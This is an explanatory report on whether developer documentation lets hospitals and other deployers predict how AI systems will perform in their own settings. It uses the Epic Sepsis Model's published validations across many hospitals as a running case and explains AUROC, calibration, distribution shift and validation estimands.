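# Can documentation alone let deployers predict whether an AI system will transfer to their setting?

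## What deployers want to predict and what documentation tells them

Most organisations that use an AI system did not build it. For example, a hospital might buy software that scores patients' risk of a complication, or a company might download a language model to answer help-desk questions. In this report, the developer is the organisation that trains and documents the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Before committing, a deployer has to guess how well and how safely the system will work with its own people, equipment and routines. Often the only evidence available is the developer's documentation, meaning everything the developer has disclosed about the system in writing.

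The developer's figures come from the source setting, meaning the place, time, population and routines that supplied the training and original test data. The deployer works in a target setting, which may resemble the source closely or hardly at all. A system transfers if it performs in the target setting as well as its documentation leads a reader to expect. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes a common experience in medicine, in which a model works well at its original hospital and worse at a new one, recovers once developers add the new hospital's data to the training set, and then may do little better than chance at a third.

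"Documentation alone" can mean two things. In the strict sense, the deployer has only the developer's papers. It may know that the model caught 80% of cases in a test at two teaching hospitals, but it has not looked up anything about its own patients. More often, the deployer also has a few summary facts about its own setting, such as the age profile of its patients, the share of them who develop the complication, or the make of its scanners. It can get these facts from annual statistics and equipment lists without running the model, and they allow calculations that the papers alone do not. Once the deployer runs the model on its own records and compares the scores with what happened, it is measuring performance rather than predicting it from documents.

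### The figures in the forecast

Developers report performance using a few standard measures, several of which are calculated from one small table of counts. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later have the complication. The hospital has set alerts to trigger at a predicted risk of 20% or higher.

| | Complication | No complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
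| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the complication whom the model does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the complication, here 80 of 260, or 31%. Nurses notice the PPV most, because it determines how often an alert sends them to a patient without the complication. All these figures depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the model catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity reported without its threshold is of little use to a deployer.

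The AUROC, also called the C statistic, is calculated without a threshold. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the complication than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. The 1,000 patients make 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the model ranked 76,500 of them correctly. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

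AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It would, however, worsen calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% have the complication. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends judging calibration from a plot of predicted against observed values. A deployer needs to know both the AUROC and the calibration. If the scores come out at half the true risk and the alert threshold stays at 20%, only patients whose true risk is 40% or more set off an alert, and the hospital misses many cases even though the model's published AUROC was accurate.

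The source of the test data also matters. In internal validation, the developer tests the model on the population it was built from, for example by holding back part of the records. This guards against overfitting, where a model picks up patterns that occur in the training records only by chance. It doesn't measure how well the model works at other hospitals, because both parts of the data share the same doctors, machines and patients. External validation tests the finished model on data from a different setting. When a deployer does this with its own data, it is called local validation.

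Some new settings differ more from the original than others. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) imagine a heart disease model developed on adults in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals would extend it to a wider population that includes the original one, while using it in primary care would apply it to different patients. They call a model transportable if it maintains its performance in a different population like this. (Causal theorists use the word more narrowly, for cases where a figure for the target setting can be calculated from source data, stated assumptions and any available target data.) Collins and colleagues repeat the maxim that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" because even a good external validation result describes only the place where it was obtained.

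### How settings differ

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The term covers several different problems.

The patients may differ. A model built on hospital inpatients and moved to a general practice will be used on people with milder disease and more similar records, which makes them harder to rank. A population's case mix is its make-up in the characteristics that matter for the prediction. A change in case mix can also make a model look better. Lasko and colleagues point out that this happens when the new population contains more of an easily recognised subtype, and that an unscrupulous tester can exploit it by filling a test set with easy negatives.

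Prevalence, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, can differ too. Heart attacks have the same immediate causes everywhere, but they are more common in some regions than others because diet, exercise, genetics and medication vary. Such differences can greatly change the PPV. Suppose the complication in the table occurs in 2% of patients instead of 10%, while sensitivity and specificity both stay at 80%. Among 1,000 patients, the model now flags 16 of the 20 true cases and 196 of the other 980, so the PPV drops from 31% to under 8%.

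A more awkward shift occurs in the relation between inputs and outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia. In its training data, patients with asthma survived more often than other pneumonia patients because doctors tended to admit them straight to intensive care. The same patients would fare much worse if sent home. Lasko and colleagues class this as a case of training a model on the wrong question, since the researchers used survival under usual inpatient care but wanted to know about survival at home. For a deployer, the effect is much the same as a shift, because the documented link between asthma and survival holds only under the source hospital's way of treating asthma. Ploddi and colleagues note that a model can even reduce its own accuracy, because if doctors act on good predictions and treat patients better, the outcomes change and the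 predictions slowly go out of date.

Finally, hospitals may measure or label the same thing differently. One model read three-dimensional scans of the retina and decided which patients needed a specialist. Lasko and colleagues report that its error rate was 5.5% on the internal test and 46% on images from another type of scanner. The developers then retrained only the part of the system that turns raw pixels into a map of tissue layers, and the error on the new scanner fell to 3%, so almost all of the added error came from the difference in measurement. A widely used sepsis model was less accurate in outside tests than in its vendor's own, partly because the outside researchers labeled cases using a more careful definition of sepsis.

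Some of these shifts are much easier to detect than others. A deployer can compare the developer's prevalence and case mix with its own and ask which scanner the developer used. But it will struggle to find out whether asthma has the same relationship to survival on its own wards without following patients to their outcomes. The shifts also occur together. Lasko and colleagues argue that medical practice makes nearly every recorded observation unstable between sites, partly because doctors order a test when they suspect something, so the presence of a result reflects local habit.

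### A problem older than machine learning

The first computer program for probabilistic diagnosis ran into this trouble in the 1960s, and its documentation was about as complete as documentation can be. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, applied Bayes' rule to congenital heart disease. Their list had 33 possible diagnoses, one of them "normal", and 50 findings, such as murmurs, blueness of the skin and age group. For each diagnosis the program computed

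P(diagnosis | findings) = P(diagnosis) × P(finding 1 | diagnosis) × P(finding 2 | diagnosis) × … ÷ S

where S is the sum of the same product over all 33 diagnoses. The method treats the findings as independent of one another once the diagnosis is known. The paper printed every number the program used, so any reader could have rebuilt it. The numbers came from published studies, from the records of 1,035 patients referred to the laboratory, and, for rare defects, from physiological reasoning.

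Warner and colleagues also told readers which numbers would hold in other populations. They wrote that the incidence of each disease and the ages of the patients might vary, but that the probability of each symptom in each disease "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". They thus allowed for shifts in prevalence, but not in how a disease presents or how doctors record it.

*Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) reported on 202 examinations of 74 patients by three physicians. In the laboratory where it was developed, the program did well by a lenient standard, giving the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 1% in 90% of cases, compared with 88% for the physicians. Two kinds of shift were already visible within that laboratory. The printed table put normal hearts at 10% of referrals, but they made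 up 32% of the new series. The program's results also depended on who examined the patient. It gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73% when using an experienced cardiologist's findings and 50% when using a trainee's.

Warner's diagnostic model failed at other sites, according to Lasko and colleagues' history of the subject. In 1966, Robert Bruce and Stephen Yarnall saw similar failures in data from three sites and attributed them to differences in the conditional probabilities, which Warner had expected to stay the same across sites. In 1973, the physician Alvan Feinstein concluded that the idea of probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed, because the accuracy of observations, their prevalence and even their definitions varied from site to site. Tim de Dombal, writing in 1981 with large surveys of how disease presents in different places, doubted that anyone could ever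 design a diagnostic program on one site's data that worked at others. His own results were slightly more encouraging, since probabilities pooled from many sites did much better at each contributing site than those from a single other site, though not quite as well as the site's own.

Readers in 1961 had the whole model and a clear statement of which parts of it would hold elsewhere. The statement was wrong, but only data from other hospitals could show that.

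### The documents and their original aims

When machine learning spread beyond research laboratories, developers often published far less than Warner had. Several groups proposed standard documents to fix this at about the same time. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, complained that people who wanted to use a trained model in a particular context could not learn about its systematic effects before deploying it. They proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record of the model's intended use, test data, decision thresholds and results for different groups of people. They hoped organisations would use the cards to compare models and decide which to adopt. They acknowledged that information about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and in that case asked for at least the basic make-up of the data by group.

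"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates by age and gender at a threshold of 0.5. These show that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling unusually often. The card also lists camera type, lighting and skin type as factors likely to matter, but gives no results for them because the public dataset lacked those labels, so a deployer with a different camera can't tell from the card how much the error rates would change. The training and test photographs also come from the same celebrity collection, so every figure on the card comes from internal validation.

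A datasheet documents a dataset as a model card documents a model. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They warned that a model is unlikely to perform well if its deployment context does not match its training or evaluation data. They wrote questions that would help a reader spot a mismatch, such as whether the sample represents a larger population, when and with what instruments the creators collected it, and how they labelled it. The analogy with electronics is limited because, as Gebru and colleagues describe, a capacitor's datasheet is backed by international standards for manufacturing conditions and tests, while Mitchell and colleagues observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests. Gebru and colleagues did not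 intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains.

For language data, Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed describing the speakers, the annotators and the variety of language. They were concerned about what they call emergent bias, which arises when people use a system in a context it wasn't designed for. Speech recognisers, for instance, work better for speakers who resemble those in the training data. A data statement should help users understand "how experimental results might generalize". Bender and Friedman expected readers to use it to reason about likely effects, which is less precise than calculating them.

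Clinical researchers have a stricter format. The TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 main items, and several cover information a forecaster wants: the number and location of the centres, the dates, the eligibility criteria, how the investigators defined and assessed the outcome, and any differences between the development and evaluation data. Collins and colleagues say the checklist is for reporting, not for judging quality, so a poor study can satisfy it in full.

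Regulated products also come with instructions for use, the developer's written guidance to whoever operates the system. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the European Union's AI Act requires information for deployers of high-risk systems. They do not think good documented results are enough to show that a system suits a particular setting. For example, they argue that high sensitivity and specificity support the claim that software can detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, but that deciding whether it should guide referrals in a particular clinic requires further validation there.

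Developers of general-purpose models publish system cards, long reports on a model's abilities, safeguards and pre-release safety tests. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) note in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* that the comparable technical reports on Llama 2 and GPT-4 can run past 50 dense pages. They also caution that the documented model's safeguards may not hold once a deployer fine-tunes it (trains it further for a specific task).

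These formats are now widely accepted, at least as norms. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for model cards and datasheets, and notes that Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring a datasheet for every training dataset admitted to a registry. There is less evidence that the documents work. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed methods and 21 empirical studies for evidence of four benefits: informing people about responsible use, helping teams collaborate on risk, prompting ethical reflection and improving governance. They found mixed support. Their list did not include predicting a performance figure for a new setting. Mitchell and colleagues had not promised that either. They called the model card one of many transparency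 tools, said it depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and wanted outside audits alongside it.

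## A running case: one sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment seems to improve survival, but in the first hours sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses. Many American hospitals therefore run software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used. Epic Systems developed the model, which runs inside the electronic health record software the company sells. Outside researchers have tested the model at more than 20 hospitals, so it is unusually easy to compare Epic's figures with theirs.

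### What Epic disclosed about version 1

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which limits overfitting. The inputs include demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication. The software recalculates the score throughout a patient's stay and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of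 Treatment*).

Epic had trained the model on pooled records from three health systems, which it did not name. Its customers had more information about the model than outsiders did. In the blog post *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), Epic wrote that customers could read the details of the model's development and that clinicians could hover over a score to see which inputs it took into account.

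*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) was an early public test of the model, and its authors included an Epic employee. It covered 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals that had obtained the model in 2017. Diagnosis codes indicated sepsis in 18% of the stays. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. Bennett and colleagues called the model moderately accurate. The score typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which is part of the usual work-up for sepsis. Staff may therefore have already noticed some of the patients it flagged.

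### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Two years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported much worse results from the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them (7%) involving sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, which they called substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so the PPV was 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

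Even the 843 correct alerts were less useful than they look, because doctors had usually given antibiotics on time anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, in its article on the study, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports that doctors would need to evaluate 109 patients for each one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

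Prevalence explains part of the gap between Colorado and Michigan. The Colorado results imply a specificity of about 81%. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 66%, the model would have a PPV of about 20% in a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis. Someone with the Colorado paper and Michigan's sepsis rate could therefore have predicted that PPV would fall from 44% to about 20%. Nothing in the paper would have led them to expect a PPV of 12%, or a sensitivity half as high. Michigan's threshold was one point higher, which would lower the sensitivity somewhat but cannot explain the lower AUROC.

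Epic objected that the study's researchers had picked a low threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a weak objection. The hospital's own operations committee had chosen the threshold, 6, which is within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would then have missed more.

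Epic also pointed to hospitals where fewer patients died of sepsis after the model was adopted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a study that gives this some support. In that before-and-after study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are more alert to sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the model prevented no deaths.

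Epic offered a better defence in its blog post, published a week after the Michigan study. It wrote that predictive models "require analysis and tuning to work properly in your clinical context", and that it had built a tool that let any customer measure the sepsis model's accuracy on its own patients. If so, a hospital should have treated the developer's figures as provisional until it had run that tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that many hospitals adopt such models without a local check.

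### Labels, antibiotics and timing

One reason researchers have suggested for version 1's poor results is that Epic and the Michigan team counted different patients as having sepsis. The Michigan team used the US public health agency's surveillance criteria, along with diagnosis codes backed by measured signs of inflammation and organ failure. In the University of Michigan's press release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, which he said rested on billing codes alone and was "imprecise". In remarks published by the trade site TechTarget, Karandeep Singh of Michigan Medicine said the difficulty is that people bill differently across services and hospitals. A model trained on billing records may therefore learn one group of hospitals' billing habits along with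 the signs of disease.

Published accounts differ on what the training label was. A summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes it as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, write that Epic used lactate values. Both could be partial descriptions of one definition, but a reader without access to Epic's customer documents can't check.

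Another suspected cause is that version 1 used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order raises the score after the doctor has acted. Such a model can look accurate in a test while giving staff little new information.

Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They used the highest score in each stay and a threshold of 6 throughout, but varied which scores they included. First they included every score until discharge, then only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Finally, they also excluded scores that came after any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

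| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Before doctors showed any suspicion, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

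Antibiotics probably explain only part of the drop, because the record also contains less information of every kind early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell more, which is consistent with the model having relied on doctors' decisions, but much of its drop may have come from the sparser records.

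The table shows why an AUROC in a developer's document can mislead a deployer. The same model's AUROC at the same hospital ranged from 0.47 to 0.87, depending on which scores the testers counted.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

Some of the variation in version 1's performance must come from the hospitals themselves, not just from differences in labels and timing. Wong, Currey and colleagues later ran it silently at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and the same stopping point at each. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV ranged from 7% to 14% at thresholds that caught 60% of cases.

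In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) looked for hospital characteristics that explained the variation in the model's performance. They used more than 800,000 hospital stays and emergency visits from 2020 to 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Hospitals usually have these facts about their own patients, so a large cancer centre could have guessed that version 1 would do worse there than elsewhere, but not by how much.

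Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 emergency department visits in 2023 at two public hospitals in Houston, whose patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes. At a threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 15% and a PPV of 8% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Counting sepsis at any time during the encounter raised these to 41% and 31%, but half of the correct alerts then came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were live during the study, so they may also have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

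Dutta and colleagues cite better results from elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.83 in a study by Cull and colleagues, who used diagnosis codes, and 0.77 in an emergency department where Currey and Tarabichi used clinical criteria. Michigan's 0.63 was near the bottom of the range, so a hospital that used it as a forecast could have been as wrong as one that used a favourable figure.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic again began with data from three health systems, but trained the model on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organ failure score rises by at least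 two points. The label still depends partly on what doctors order.

Hospitals can also fine-tune version 2 on their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Outside researchers got Epic's figures for the new version informally. In an online meeting in February 2025, two Epic employees told Wong, Currey and colleagues that the AUROC had been 0.83 to 0.86 at three internal validation sites. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, with a PPV of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%.

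Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed a large academic hospital that takes complex referrals. Emory Healthcare contributed six academic and community hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth contributed one hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients. All four systems had fine-tuned the model before the test. To compare results fairly across sites, the researchers found the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

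| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The prevalence figures leave out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give them a usable score. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. It also held up much better than version 1 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

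A later study by Dutta and colleagues is less reassuring on timing. They ran a locally trained version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based system, without showing staff the scores. The overall AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded scores produced after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first lactate test.

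### How the forecasts for version 2 held up

The developer's AUROC range was a good guide. Michigan's result was just below it, and the other three systems' results were within or above it. However, fine-tuning uses the deployer's own records and outcomes, so none of these results shows how well the documented model would have transferred unchanged.

A test at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, comes closer. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the standard version 2, with no local tuning, on 31,951 stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the sensitivity was 62% and the PPV 14.5%. These figures are close to what Epic had reported from its own sites. The match was probably helped by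 the researchers using Epic's definition of sepsis and scoring each stay once. It is still a real success for the documentation, at one health system.

The threshold was much less predictable. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If both had used 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would have caught at least 60% but with more false alarms than it needed to reach that level. Fine-tuning may have stretched or compressed the scores differently at each site, so the standard model's thresholds might vary less. Epic let each hospital choose its final threshold based on local validation, but a hospital that had only the recommended starting value couldn't tell whether its own best threshold would be higher or lower.

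Staff would also face more alerts than a reader might infer from the PPV. At the four systems, they would have to respond to 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay, and 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within the next 12 hours. These figures count every score separately instead of counting each stay once. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

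Finally, AUROC varied by 0.10 across the four outside systems, compared with 0.03 across the three sites Epic reported to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Sepsis models in general vary even more. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies and estimated that a comparable model in a new population could have an AUROC from about 0.66 to 0.98.

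Differences in patients explain some of this spread. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at Oregon. Emory and MetroHealth probably saw many people who were soon sent home from the emergency department, and these people are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues' results from Mass General Brigham support this. There, 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that sepsis is generally easier to predict when it starts outside the hospital than when it starts on a ward, and the two systems with the highest AUROCs had more cases that started outside.

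The choice of sepsis definition also still affected the results. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of version 2 scores with three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The 0.89 was for Sepsis-3, which the model was trained on. The 0.94 was for a definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting. But at a comparable balance of missed cases and false alarms, that definition gave a PPV of only 7%, against 11% for Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients met it.

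Epic did warn that version 2's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count, and it advised ignoring them. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The hospitals had the same instruction from Epic, but they differed in how quickly they drew and processed blood.

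## Stating the forecast and reading the documents against it

From Epic's AUROC range for version 2, hospitals could predict fairly well how the scores would rank patients, but not where to set the threshold or how many alerts their nurses would have to answer. A deployer should therefore decide what it wants to predict before reading the developer's papers, because otherwise it will tend to adopt whichever measure the developer chose to report.

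### Writing the forecast down

A usable forecast for a clinical model specifies how the hospital defines the outcome, which patients the forecast covers, when the model makes its prediction, what threshold triggers an alert and which performance measure is used. It also specifies how large an error in the predicted performance would make the hospital regret its decision.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and drug trials have guidelines for specifying it. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) adapts the idea to prediction models. The framework has six attributes. The prediction task, the model and the performance criteria stay the same from testing to use, while the clinical context, the patient population and the technical requirements (such as how complete the data must be) may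 change.

Alpers and Westphal also separate the theoretical estimand, the performance one wants to know, from the empirical estimand, which is what the available data can measure. They wrote for researchers planning a validation study, but the distinction also suits deployers. A deployer's theoretical estimand is performance on its own wards next year, and its empirical estimand is the performance that the developer or an outside team measured. Sperrin and colleagues had earlier named the difference between the validation setting and the intended setting the "validation gap" and urged researchers to report it. Alpers and Westphal describe this gap as the full list of differences between the two estimands.

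Here is such a list for the Tufts test of version 2 and an imaginary hospital that is thinking of switching the model on.

| Attribute | Tufts test | Imaginary hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | Sepsis-3 | Sepsis as defined for quality reporting |
| Model | Standard version 2 | Standard version 2 |
| Performance criteria | AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and PPV at a threshold of 25 | Sensitivity and number of stays flagged at a threshold of 25 |
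| Clinical context | Three hospitals around Boston, August to October 2024, scores hidden from staff | One rural hospital, 2027, alerts shown to nurses |
| Patient population | All emergency and inpatient stays, average age 52 | Ward patients, most of them over 69 |
| Technical requirements | Stays with long gaps in the early scores left out | Every stay counts |

A mismatch in the first three rows means the hospital is looking at the wrong figure. The sensitivity for Sepsis-3 doesn't measure how well the system detects sepsis under a different definition, however similar the two hospitals are. The hospital can look for another figure in the documents or change its question, here by adopting Sepsis-3 itself. Mismatches in the last three rows are harder to handle, because the figure measures what the hospital wants to know, but somewhere else, and somebody has to judge how much that matters.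 Alpers and Westphal have no scale for this judgment. Their method describes the gap in words, so a long list of trivial differences can look worse than a single serious one.

The hospital should set the tolerable error according to the decision it faces. Suppose the imaginary hospital has 1,000 stays a month and knows from its own records that 70 of them involve sepsis. With the Tufts sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 88%, the model would flag about 160 stays a month, 43 of them correctly. If the sepsis team has time to review 200 flagged stays, the hospital can accept a specificity as low as 83%. It could therefore use a forecast of 88% that might be three points too high, but not one that might be ten points too high.

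The hospital could then forecast that, from January to June 2027, the standard version 2 with a threshold of 25 will flag no more than 200 of every 1,000 ward stays and at least 55% of Sepsis-3 cases on the wards before onset. After June, anyone with access to the records could check whether the forecast was right.

Epic lets hospitals tune version 2 on their own records, so a hospital naming the model must also choose whether to forecast the performance of the standard model or the result of tuning it has not yet done. Alpers and Westphal treat these as separate estimands, the performance of one fixed model and the expected performance of a learning procedure. The Tufts result is evidence about the first, and the results from the four health systems that had tuned the model are evidence about the second.

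The forecast also depends on the dates of the training data. If a hospital builds a model from its records for 1990 to 2000 and never updates it, the time gap between the training data and current patients grows every year, and a forecast made at the start gradually becomes less reliable. Retraining the model each year on the latest ten years of records keeps that gap constant.

Researchers are often vague about what kind of transfer they are testing. Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that a keyword search had flagged as possibly including an external validation. Fifty specified the kind of transfer they were testing, most often transfer to other sites. Another 23 were vague about it, and the remaining 17 only discussed external validation as future work. A deployer will often have to work out the empirical estimand from the details of a paper's methods.

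### One set of scores, two AUROCs

The Tufts study shows how much the wording can matter. For the same model and patients, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted individual predictions.

Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, so a long stay yields hundreds of scores, but a per-stay analysis needs a single score. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC of 0.86 measures how well these scores separate the two groups.

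For the per-prediction analysis, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour, starting two hours after admission. This gave an AUROC for each hour of the stay, and 0.62 is their average, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's performance. The analyst has to know when sepsis began to choose the right eight hours, but ward staff don't know that when an alert appears. The method also discards false alarms. Suppose a patient's score passes 25 on Monday, drops, and passes 25 again on Thursday, a few hours before sepsis sets in. The per-stay analysis counts Thursday's alert as a success and ignores Monday's. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients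 with sepsis, so most of them had little time to set off a false alarm.

The two analyses imply very different workloads for staff. The per-stay PPV of 14.5% means about six false alerts for each true one, while the per-prediction PPV of 4% means 24. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come shortly before onset.

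Both figures have legitimate uses. A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will trigger an alert in the hours before onset can use the per-stay sensitivity. One planning how many nurses it needs to answer alerts should use the per-prediction figures. The per-prediction figures also depend on the analyst's choices, such as the eight-hour window, and Tuttle and colleagues admit that they are harder to interpret clinically.

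A reader can't convert one kind of AUROC into the other by subtracting a standard amount. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour window, a drop of about 0.07, compared with 0.24 at Tufts. The drop at Tufts may be larger because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and high scores were also most common early on. That pattern would raise an AUROC that pooled all hours, even if the model could not tell which new arrivals would develop sepsis.

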